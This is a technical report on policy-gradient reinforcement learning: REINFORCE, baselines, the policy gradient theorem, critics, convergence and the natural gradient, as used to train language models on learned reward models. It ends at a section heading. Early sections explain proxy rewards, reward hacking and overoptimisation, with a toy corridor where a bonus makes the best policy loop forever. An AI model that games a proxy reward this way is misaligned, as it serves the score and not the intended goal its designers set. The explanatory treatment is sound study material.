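# Policy-gradient reinforcement learning and PPO as optimisers of learned reward functions

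## Policies, returns and learned rewards

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that change a neural network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that raises the network's expected reward. The best known, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), dates from 2017, and its first tests were on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the standard way to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on rewards derived from human judgements. Another trained network computes these rewards, and it makes mistakes. A policy-gradient method raises the score even where the score is wrong, so past some point the language model's behaviour can get worse by the standard its designers intended.

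### States, actions and returns

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a task small enough to work out by hand. Five cells lie in a row, numbered here from 1 to 5. An agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. The run ends when the agent enters cell 1 or cell 5. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

The cell the agent occupies is the *state*, written $s$, and the move it makes is the *action*, $a$. Each step is a *transition*, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state. In the corridor they are all 0 or 1, but on a slippery floor a step to the right might leave the agent where it was one time in ten. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what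 happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state is what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls "a sufficient summary of the past". If cell 5 gave a reward only to an agent that had already visited cell 2, the cell number would no longer be enough, and the state would also have to record the visit.

A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. This report is mainly about policies that are neural networks with parameters $\theta$, but the corridor example can use a simpler one that moves left or right with probability one half each in every cell. An *episode* is one run from start to finish.

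The *return* is the total reward from some step onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that walks straight from cell 3 to cell 5 earns a return of 0.9, because the reward comes on the second step. An agent that first steps into cell 2 and then walks to cell 5 earns $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, and one that walks left twice earns 0.

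Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, and it favours short routes. The effect can be mild. In Murphy's example with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At $\gamma = 0$, an agent in cell 3 has no reason to prefer either direction, because only the next reward counts. The same is true of a perfect player in cell 3 at $\gamma = 1$, because it can step left and still come back to collect the full reward. Even so, tasks with a known end often use $\gamma = 1$.

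### Value and advantage

The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. For the coin-flip policy in cell 3 it takes one line to compute. Two steps right have probability 1/4 and earn 0.9. Two steps left have probability 1/4 and earn nothing. Otherwise the agent is back in cell 3 after two steps, with everything still to come worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ of what it was. So

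$$V(3) = \tfrac14 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12 \times 0.81 \times V(3),$$

which gives $V(3) \approx 0.38$. The same reasoning gives about 0.17 for cell 2 and 0.67 for cell 4.

The *action-value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. From cell 3, a step right leads to cell 4, so $Q(3, \text{right}) = 0.9 \times 0.67 \approx 0.60$, while $Q(3, \text{left}) = 0.9 \times 0.17 \approx 0.15$.

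The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

In cell 3 the advantage is about +0.225 for a step right and −0.225 for a step left. Advantages weighted by the policy's probabilities always average to zero, because $V$ is the policy's average of $Q$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares these quantities to chess: $V$ is the value of a position for a player with fixed habits, $Q$ is the value of the position together with the next move, and the advantage is how much that move improves on the player's habit. An advantage is therefore relative to a particular policy. For an agent that steps right every time, stepping right in cell 3 has an advantage of zero.

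### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the model is a policy. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition deterministically appends that token to the text. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the answer reaches a maximum length. The reward is 0 at every token except the last, where the whole answer $y$ receives a single score $R(x,y)$. Han and Hu use no discount. The Markov property holds trivially because the state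 contains the entire history.

The value of a half-written answer is then the average final score over all the ways the model might finish it. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets it right 60% of the time. The prompt has a value of 0.6, and the words "The capital is" barely change that. If the next token is "Sydney" and the model corrects itself only one time in twenty, the value falls to 0.05, and that token has an advantage of −0.55. Training provides only the final 0 or 1, not these intermediate values. The algorithms in later sections differ largely in how they estimate each token's contribution to the final score.

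A coarser description, also common, treats the complete answer as a single action. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training language models with rule-based rewards, calls this the "response-level" formulation. The prompt is the only state, and the episode ends after one step. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise defines a policy as a probability distribution over whole completions. The advantage of an answer is then its score minus the average score for that prompt, so a correct answer about Australia has an advantage of 0.4. Without discounting, the advantages of an answer's tokens add up to the advantage of the answer. The two descriptions differ in whether an algorithm tries to divide that total among the tokens.

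### Rewards computed by rule and rewards from a model

In the corridor, as in an Atari game, the reward follows a rule that a few lines of code can compute. For some language-model tasks, a program can also compute the reward, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or running a piece of code against a set of tests. Many goals have no such rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. People can recognise the behaviour, but it is unclear how to write it as a function of the robot's sensor readings. Asking a person to score every attempt would take far too long, since training can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead had people compare pairs of short clips, covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions,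 and fitted a neural network to the comparisons so that it could score the rest.

Such a network is a *reward model*. For language models, it is typically a small addition to a pretrained language model, according to Murphy, and it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Its training data usually consists of human choices between two answers to the same prompt. Its score is a prediction of what people would prefer, so it can be wrong, unlike a game score, which is correct by definition because the rules define what counts as a point. The errors are likely to be larger for answers unlike the ones it was trained on. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, whereas designers can change or replace a learned one.

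### Proxy reward and true reward

Training optimises a score called the *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, the intended quality, which nobody can measure directly in most applications. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified whenever it does not rank answers in the same order as the true objective. They also apply the distinction to rule-based rewards. A checker that tests only the final answer scores a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same as a sound derivation, so it too is a proxy if the reasoning matters.

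The corridor shows how a proxy can be sound at first and fail later. Suppose the designer worries that the agent will wander, and adds a bonus of 0.3 for every entry into cell 4. The true reward is still 1 for reaching cell 5. Under the coin-flip policy, stepping right is the better move in every cell by both the proxy and the true reward. In cell 4, stepping right has a proxy value of 1 and stepping back only 0.57. Suppose the policy then learns to step right from cell 3 every time, but still flips a coin elsewhere. Stepping back from cell 4 now has a proxy value of 1.13, because the agent will return at once and collect another bonus. The best policy by the proxy moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 for ever. Its proxy return is about 1.58, against 1.2 for walking straight to the goal, but its true return is 0 because it never reaches cell 5.

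So the two rewards agreed under one policy but not under another. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) accounts for this by defining a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Training moves the policy away from that base policy, and the definition does not guarantee that the correlation holds over the states and actions the trained policy visits.

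Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) traces the law to a 1975 publication by the economist Charles Goodhart. In reinforcement learning, *reward hacking* means earning proxy reward through behaviour that the true reward does not favour. *Overoptimisation* means continuing to raise the proxy reward after the true reward has begun to fall. Researchers have measured this effect in some detail since 2022.

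### Measuring how far a policy has moved

If a proxy is reliable only near the policy that produced its data, it helps to have a number for "near". The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how much more probable $P$ makes them than $Q$ does. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Take a policy that steps right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, and compare it with the coin flip:

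$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Their order matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. From the coin flip to the 0.9 policy, the divergence is about 0.51 nats. It is infinite if $P$ can produce an outcome to which $Q$ gives probability zero. For language models, the divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. Two models that differ by 0.37 nats at each token differ by 37 nats over a 100-token answer, so a figure for whole answers is hard to interpret without their length.

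### The problem of improving the policy

The aim of training is to choose $\theta$ so as to maximise the expected return from the start of an episode, $J(\theta)$. Gradient ascent would do this by repeating the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta),$$

where $\nabla_\theta J$ is the vector of derivatives of $J$ with respect to each parameter and $\alpha$ is a small step size.

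In the corridor this is easy. If the policy steps right with probability $p$ in every cell, the calculation for the coin flip generalises to

$$J(p) = \frac{0.9\,p^2}{1 - 1.62\,p(1-p)}.$$

This rises from 0.38 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.53 at $p = 0.6$ and 0.9 at $p = 1$, and it is easy to differentiate. But we can write down the formula only because the corridor has few paths and its rewards and transitions are known in advance. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and training can sample and score only a handful of them for each prompt.

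The score of a drawn answer also has no useful derivative with respect to $\theta$, because a tiny change in $\theta$ changes the probabilities smoothly but either leaves the drawn answer the same or switches it to a different one. The reward function may not provide a derivative either. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm for language and image models, assumes only that training can query the reward function for a score, and the function's exact form can remain unknown. A test suite that returns "pass" or "fail" meets this assumption, as does a person with a rating form.

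Training provides a batch of sampled answers, a score for each, and the probability the policy gave each answer, which the network can compute and differentiate. A policy-gradient method has to estimate $\nabla_\theta J$ from these alone.

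## 1988 to 1999: The gradient of expected return

### REINFORCE

Take a whole answer $y$ as a single action. The expected reward is a sum over all possible answers,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y),$$

and only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is $\sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)$. That sum has far too many terms to compute, and it is not yet an average over answers that the policy draws. The chain rule for the logarithm turns it into one. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$,

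$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

This is the *log-derivative identity*. Substituting it gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

To estimate the gradient, a program draws an answer, obtains its score, computes the gradient of the answer's log-probability and multiplies that gradient by the score. A single estimate may be far off, but it is *unbiased*, so the average over many draws approaches the true gradient.

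The policy-gradient update uses the reward only as a number that multiplies a vector. It never needs the reward's derivative, so any scorer can supply the reward, including a reward model that is sometimes wrong.

The computer scientist Ronald Williams worked out this method in technical reports from 1986 to 1988. The standard reference is Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which gives the update as

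$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $b$ is a number called the *baseline*. The name REINFORCE is an acronym that spells out the formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is $\alpha$, the offset reinforcement is $R - b$, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability.

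The same argument covers episodes with many steps. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms vanish from the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. What remains is

$$R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

so the program needs no model of the environment. For a language model the sum runs over tokens, and every token in an answer gets the same weight. If the model answers the question about Australia correctly, the update raises the probability of "The capital is" by the same rule as it raises that of "Canberra". Williams describes this as spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times, and reports that the episodic version was especially slow in simulations. Where rewards arrive during an episode, a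 simple improvement is to weight each action by the return from that step onward, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. It makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end.

Williams also showed how the method can be combined with backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a neural network. If the network is deterministic except for a random choice at its output, as a language model is, backpropagation can compute $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ exactly, and sampling is needed only to measure how good the choice was.

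### Why subtracting a baseline helps

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with rewards of 101 and 100. It has one parameter $\theta$ and chooses the better action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, currently 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action is $1-p$ for the better action and $-p$ for the worse one, so here it is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$.

| Action drawn | Reward | Estimate with no baseline | Estimate with baseline 100.5 |
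|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 101 | 50.5 | 0.25 |
| Worse | 100 | −50 | 0.25 |
| Average | 100.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The true gradient is 0.25, since $J = 100 + p$ and the derivative of $p$ is $p(1-p)$. The estimates in both columns average to this value, but without a baseline each one misses by about 50 in either direction. The error of the average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing the typical error to the size of the gradient takes about 40,000 draws without the baseline and one draw with it.

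The mean stays the same because probabilities always sum to 1. For any number $b$ that does not depend on the action drawn,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big] = b \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The baseline can therefore vary with the state or prompt without biasing the gradient estimate, but it cannot depend on the sampled action. If $b$ were the reward of the sampled action, every estimate would be zero and the policy would never learn.

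A bad baseline can also change which policy training produces. With a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, a first draw of the worse action in the example moves $\theta$ from 0 to −5 and cuts the better action's probability from 50% to 0.7%. The policy then mostly draws the worse action, and since that action's reward is positive, each draw lowers $\theta$ a little further. Williams describes this case as a biased random walk, which has some probability of settling on the worse action even though it moves toward the better one on average. Any baseline between the two rewards prevents this. With the baseline of 100.5, for example, the first update raises $\theta$ by 0.025 whichever action the policy draws.

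The obvious baseline is the average reward, and Williams reports that a running average greatly speeds up learning. The average does not quite minimise the noise, however. When $p = 0.9$ in the example, the average reward is 100.9, and the two possible gradient estimates are 0.01 and 0.81. A baseline of 100.1 makes both of them 0.09, the true gradient. The least noisy baseline is an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared size of each action's log-probability gradient. It is harder to estimate, and Williams cites simulations in which it brought only a slight gain. Recent methods for language models use the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline.

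### Value-based methods in 1999

REINFORCE attracted little attention in the 1990s because it learned slowly. The dominant approach was to estimate the action-value function $Q$ and take the action with the highest estimate. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) list two problems with this approach in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*.

An arbitrarily small change in an estimated value can change which action ranks highest. The policy then changes abruptly, which alters the states it visits and the data for the next estimates. Earlier work had shown that Q-learning, Sarsa (a close relative of Q-learning) and dynamic programming could all fail to settle on any policy in simple tasks with simple approximators, even when the algorithm found the best available approximation at every step.

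The other problem is that picking the highest estimate gives a deterministic policy, while the best policy may be random. If an agent can tell all its states apart, some deterministic policy is always optimal. An approximator that treats different states as the same removes this guarantee. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018), illustrates the point with a corridor of three cells and a goal at the right-hand end. Every step costs 1, and in the middle cell the two actions are swapped, so that "right" moves the agent left. All three cells look identical to the agent, so its policy is a single probability $p$ of choosing "right". Solving for the value of the first cell gives

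$$V = -\frac{4 - 2p}{p(1-p)}.$$

A value-based method that chooses at random 10% of the time and otherwise picks its preferred action can only reach $p = 0.95$ or $p = 0.05$. According to Kang's lecture slides on the example, these policies score below −44 and −82, while the best probability, about 0.59, scores about −11.6. A policy-gradient method can reach 0.59 because it adjusts $p$ directly. It also avoids the jumps, since a small change in $\theta$ causes only a small change in the policy and in how often the agent visits each state.

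### The policy gradient theorem

What policy-gradient methods lacked was a way to use learned values without losing the correct gradient. Sutton and colleagues started from a formula for the gradient in terms of $Q$. Peter Marbach and John Tsitsiklis had discussed a version of it in 1998 for tasks scored by average reward per step. Sutton and colleagues gave a simpler proof and extended the result to tasks that begin in a fixed start state $s_0$, where $J(\theta) = V^\pi(s_0)$. Define the discounted number of visits to each state as

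$$d^\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid s_0, \pi).$$

The theorem is then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The proof starts from the fact that a state's value is the policy's average of its action values, $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$. The product rule gives

$$\nabla V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a) + \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla Q^\pi(s,a).$$

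Call the first sum $g(s)$. For the second, write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ as the immediate reward plus $\gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$. The reward and the transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so only the next state's value contributes to the derivative:

$$\nabla V^\pi(s) = g(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s \to s')\, \nabla V^\pi(s'),$$

where $\Pr(s \to s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step under the policy. The same equation holds at $s'$. Substituting it into itself again and again, starting from $s_0$, produces $g(s_0)$, then $\gamma$ times the average of $g$ after one step, then $\gamma^2$ times its average after two steps, and so on. The leftover term shrinks to zero because of the discount, or because the episode ends. Collecting the terms for each state gives $\sum_s d^\pi(s)\, g(s)$, which is the theorem.

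The five-cell corridor from the previous section provides a check on the theorem. For a policy that steps right with probability $p$ everywhere, differentiating the formula for $J(p)$ at $p = 0.5$ gives 1.51. By the theorem, the gradient is the sum over cells of discounted visits times the gap between the values of stepping right and stepping left. Cell 3 has 1.68 visits and a gap of 0.45. Cells 2 and 4 have 0.76 visits each, with gaps of 0.34 and 0.66. The total is again 1.51.

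The formula contains no derivative of $d^\pi$, even though changing the policy changes which states the agent visits. $Q$ already accounts for that effect. In cell 3, stepping right is better only because it leads to cell 4, and the gap of 0.45 includes the value of being there. Any change to the policy in cell 4 appears in the term for cell 4. A separate derivative of $d^\pi$ would count the same consequences twice.

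The policy gradient theorem's formula does not contain the derivative of $d^\pi$, which depends on the environment's transition probabilities, and the agent usually does not know these. The agent can therefore estimate the formula by running the policy and recording the states it reaches. Applying the log-derivative identity at each state turns the inner sum into an average over sampled actions, and replacing $Q$ with the observed return $G_t$ gives REINFORCE.

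The argument about baselines also carries over. Since $\sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$ in every state, subtracting any function of the state from $Q$ leaves the gradient unchanged. Sutton and colleagues recommend subtracting the best available estimate of $V^\pi(s)$, which turns $Q$ into the advantage. In the Australia example, a correct answer then has a weight of 0.4 rather than 1, and a wrong one −0.6 rather than 0.

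### Actors and critics

A sampled return is an unbiased estimate of $Q$, but it includes the luck of every later step. *Actor-critic* methods, which date from the early 1980s, train a second function to predict values and use its predictions to judge actions. The policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. After one step, the critic's estimate of the advantage is

$$r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

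In the Australia example, a critic that has learned the correct values can give the token "Sydney" its advantage of −0.55 immediately, even when the model later corrects itself and scores 1. If the critic wrongly values the Sydney answer at 0.5 rather than 0.05, the estimate is only −0.1, and collecting more samples does not correct it. Sutton and Barto use this bias to distinguish actor-critic methods from REINFORCE with a baseline. A learned value adds no bias if it serves only as a baseline, estimated before the action, but also using the estimated value of the next state to judge the action introduces bias. Generalized advantage estimation, from 2015, blends estimates based on sampled returns with estimates based on the critic's values.

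The second theorem in Sutton and colleagues' paper identifies a case in which an imperfect critic causes no error at all. Let $f_w(s,a)$ be a critic with parameters $w$ that predicts $Q^\pi$. The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that training has brought the critic to a local minimum of its squared error on the states and actions that the policy produces. At such a point the derivative of the squared error is zero:

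$$\sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big[Q^\pi(s,a) - f_w(s,a)\big]\, \nabla_w f_w(s,a) = 0.$$

The second is *compatibility* between critic and policy:

$$\nabla_w f_w(s,a) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Using the second condition to replace $\nabla_w f_w$ in the first gives

$$\sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big[Q^\pi(s,a) - f_w(s,a)\big] = 0.$$

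The left-hand side is the error in the gradient from replacing $Q^\pi$ with $f_w$ in the policy gradient theorem. It is zero, so the critic gives the true gradient. The critic's individual predictions may still be poor, but their errors cancel in every direction the policy's parameters can move.

The natural way to satisfy compatibility is to set $f_w(s,a) = w^\top \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, a linear function of the policy's own log-probability gradients. According to a footnote in the paper, Tsitsiklis remarked that a linear form may be the only one that works. Such a critic averages to zero over the actions in each state, so it estimates advantages rather than action values. It also needs one weight for every policy parameter, which means billions for a large language model. Pitis (2020) notes in seminar slides on the paper that practitioners use biased, incompatible critics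 because they perform better. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to building a critic, but it does show that low prediction error does not guarantee a correct gradient.

### Convergence

Sutton and colleagues' third theorem concerns an algorithm that repeatedly fits a compatible critic to the current policy and then takes one gradient step. If rewards and the policy's second derivatives are bounded, and the step sizes shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit, the gradient of $J$ converges to zero. Sutton and colleagues describe this as the first proof that a form of policy iteration with general differentiable function approximation converges to a locally optimal policy. Strictly, though, a zero gradient can also occur on a plateau or at a saddle point. The theorem also assumes exact expectations rather than sampled ones, and it does not establish how good the final policy is.

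For two decades there was little theory on that last question. $J$ is not a concave function of the parameters, so gradient ascent might stop at a poor policy. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved that gradient ascent converges to the global optimum for a softmax policy with a separate parameter for every action in every state. A *softmax* turns each state's parameters into action probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The proof assumes that the gradients are exact, the step size is small enough and training episodes can start in any state.

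The last condition concerns exploration. Agarwal and colleagues also analysed a chain of $H+2$ states with a reward only at the far end, where one of four actions leads forward. They used a simpler policy whose parameters are the action probabilities. If the forward action has a probability below 1/4 in every state, then for long chains the gradient is no larger than $(1/3)^{H/4}$, although the policy is far from optimal. At $H = 600$ that is less than $10^{-71}$. A gradient estimated from samples would almost always be exactly zero, because the sampled runs would almost never reach the reward. A small gradient therefore does not show that a policy is good, and in practice policy-gradient training needs a starting policy that already earns some reward.

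The proof for softmax policies gave no rate of convergence. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) showed that the remaining gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. No analysis can improve on this rate, so closing 99% of the gap can take ten times as many steps as closing 90%. In a task with one state, the bound on the gap is proportional to $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training.

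The dependence on $c$ can dominate everything else. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it needed more than 7,000. The reason is that the gradient for each action's parameter is its probability times its advantage,

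$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\,\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. From the bad start this comes to about 0.009 for the best action and 0.038 for the second best, so the second best grows faster and takes over. The average reward then approaches 0.9, which leaves the best action with an advantage of only about 0.1, multiplied by a tiny probability. This happens with exact gradients and correct rewards, so neither better sampling nor a better reward function would prevent it.

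Convergence can be much slower on tasks with many states. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes constructed tasks in which softmax policy gradient needs exponential time or longer just to reduce the gap to a constant level. This is consistent with the $1/t$ rate because $c$ can be extremely small.

A common remedy is to add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Mei and colleagues proved that with this bonus and exact gradients, the gap shrinks exponentially fast. The policy then converges to the optimum of the modified objective rather than the original one. With a bonus weight of 0.1 in the three-action example, the final policy takes the best action 73% of the time and the second best 27%.

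None of these rates applies directly to a language model, whose parameters affect all states at once and whose gradients are estimated from samples. The gradient formula still suggests that training will barely raise the probability of a good answer that the model almost never produces, however high its reward.

### The missing discount factor

In its sampled form, the policy gradient theorem for discounted tasks reads

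$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount appears inside $Q^\pi$ and again as the factor $\gamma^t$ in front, which comes from $d^\pi$. Sutton and Barto's pseudocode for REINFORCE includes the outer factor, but most working code understandably omits it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is about 0.007 at step 500, so a policy trained with it would learn almost nothing from late states.

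Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, asked whether the update without this factor is the gradient of some other objective. They proved that in general it is not. Their counterexample has two states. In state 1, one action leads to state 2 and the other ends the episode. In state 2, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, and both end the episode. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the good action in each state, each with its own parameter, and write $p_1'$ and $p_2'$ for their derivatives. The update without the outer factor has the components

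$$F_1 = \gamma\, p_1'\, p_2, \qquad F_2 = p_1\, p_2'.$$

If $F$ were the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ would equal the derivative of $F_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$, because the order of differentiation does not matter. The first is $\gamma\, p_1' p_2'$ and the second is $p_1' p_2'$, so they agree only when $\gamma = 1$.

An update can be useful without being a gradient, but Nota and Thomas also showed that this one can lead to the worst possible policy. In another example, the agent has a single parameter and must use the same action probabilities in every state. Action A earns 1 at the first step and loses 2 at the second, but then brings a reward of 100. Action B has the same amounts with the signs reversed. With or without discounting, always choosing A is the best policy and always choosing B is the worst. With $\gamma = 0$, each $Q$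 contains only the immediate reward, and the update gives both steps equal weight. The second step's push towards B is twice as strong as the first step's push towards A, so the policy converges to always choosing B. The correct gradient would give the second step a weight of zero and move towards A.

Nota and Thomas then reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular code library, including PPO. All eight omit the factor, and only one of the papers mentions it. Two papers present an incorrect formula as the gradient of their objective. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return that uses discounted action values in place of undiscounted ones.

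The result concerns an update whose data change along with the policy, whereas PPO collects a batch of samples, holds it fixed and maximises a surrogate objective that does have a gradient. The problem also disappears in one-step episodes and when $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models. For robots and games, a method that drops the factor loses the standard guarantee of reaching a point where the gradient of its stated objective is zero. Such methods still work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas leave open why.

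## 2001 to 2015: Limiting how far one update can move the policy

A gradient describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change in the parameters, but training has to take steps of finite size. In supervised learning, too large a step does limited harm because the data stay the same and later steps can undo the damage. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own data. After one bad update, a walking robot may fall over immediately in every episode, so the next batch contains almost nothing about walking. One unlucky draw caused the same problem in the previous section's two-action example.

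Very small steps avoid this but waste data. The policy gradient is an average over actions drawn from the current policy, so a strict implementation discards each batch after one step, because the policy has changed. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that taking several steps on the same batch often causes "destructively large policy updates". It would help to know how far the policy can move before gradients estimated from the old batch become unreliable.

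### The natural gradient

A step size limits how far the parameters move, which is a poor measure of how much the behaviour changes. In the earlier two-action policy, the better action has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Moving $\theta$ from 0 to 2 raises $p$ from 0.50 to 0.88, a KL divergence of 0.43 nats, while moving it from 6 to 8 raises $p$ from 0.9975 to 0.9997, a divergence of only 0.003 nats. According to OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a guide for programmers, this is why a single bad step can collapse a policy's performance.

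Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, proposed measuring the step by the change in the policy's action probabilities instead. For a small step $\Delta\theta$, the average KL divergence between the old and new policies is about $\tfrac12 \Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, where

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)^\top\big]$$

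is the *Fisher information matrix*, averaged over the states and actions that the policy produces. Among all steps of the same size by this measure, the one that raises $J$ fastest points along the *natural gradient*,

$$F^{-1} \nabla_\theta J.$$

The ordinary gradient is the special case in which $F$ is the identity matrix, as if every parameter had the same effect on behaviour.

In the two-action example, $F = p(1-p)$, and the ordinary gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two rewards. The natural gradient is the difference alone, so it does not shrink as the policy becomes more certain. For a softmax policy with one state, the components of the natural gradient are the advantages, up to a constant that does not affect the policy. From the bad start in Mei and colleagues' three-action example, the ordinary gradient was more than four times larger for the second-best action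 than for the best. The natural gradient is 0.85 for the best action and 0.75 for the second best, so the best action gains on the second best.

Kakade also proved that if a compatible critic, as defined by Sutton and colleagues, fits the action values as closely as it can, its weight vector $w$ equals the natural gradient.

The difference can be enormous when the agent rarely visits some states. Kakade built a task with two states in which staying in the first earns 1 per step, staying in the second earns 2, and moving between them earns nothing. The agent initially spent 80% of its time in the first state. The ordinary gradient weights each state by how often the agent visits it, so the agent learned to stay in the first state before it learned much about the second. Its share of time in the second state fell from 0.2 to $10^{-7}$, and the average reward stayed near 1 for a very long time.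 The natural gradient reached the optimal policy about $10^7$ times faster. These runs used exact gradients, and a method that estimated them from samples would have almost no data from the second state during the plateau.

Kakade also found that the natural gradient did much better than the ordinary gradient in Tetris, though on a smaller board the ordinary gradient eventually reached the same score. The natural gradient gives only a direction, so the program needs another way to choose how far to move the policy.

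### The surrogate objective

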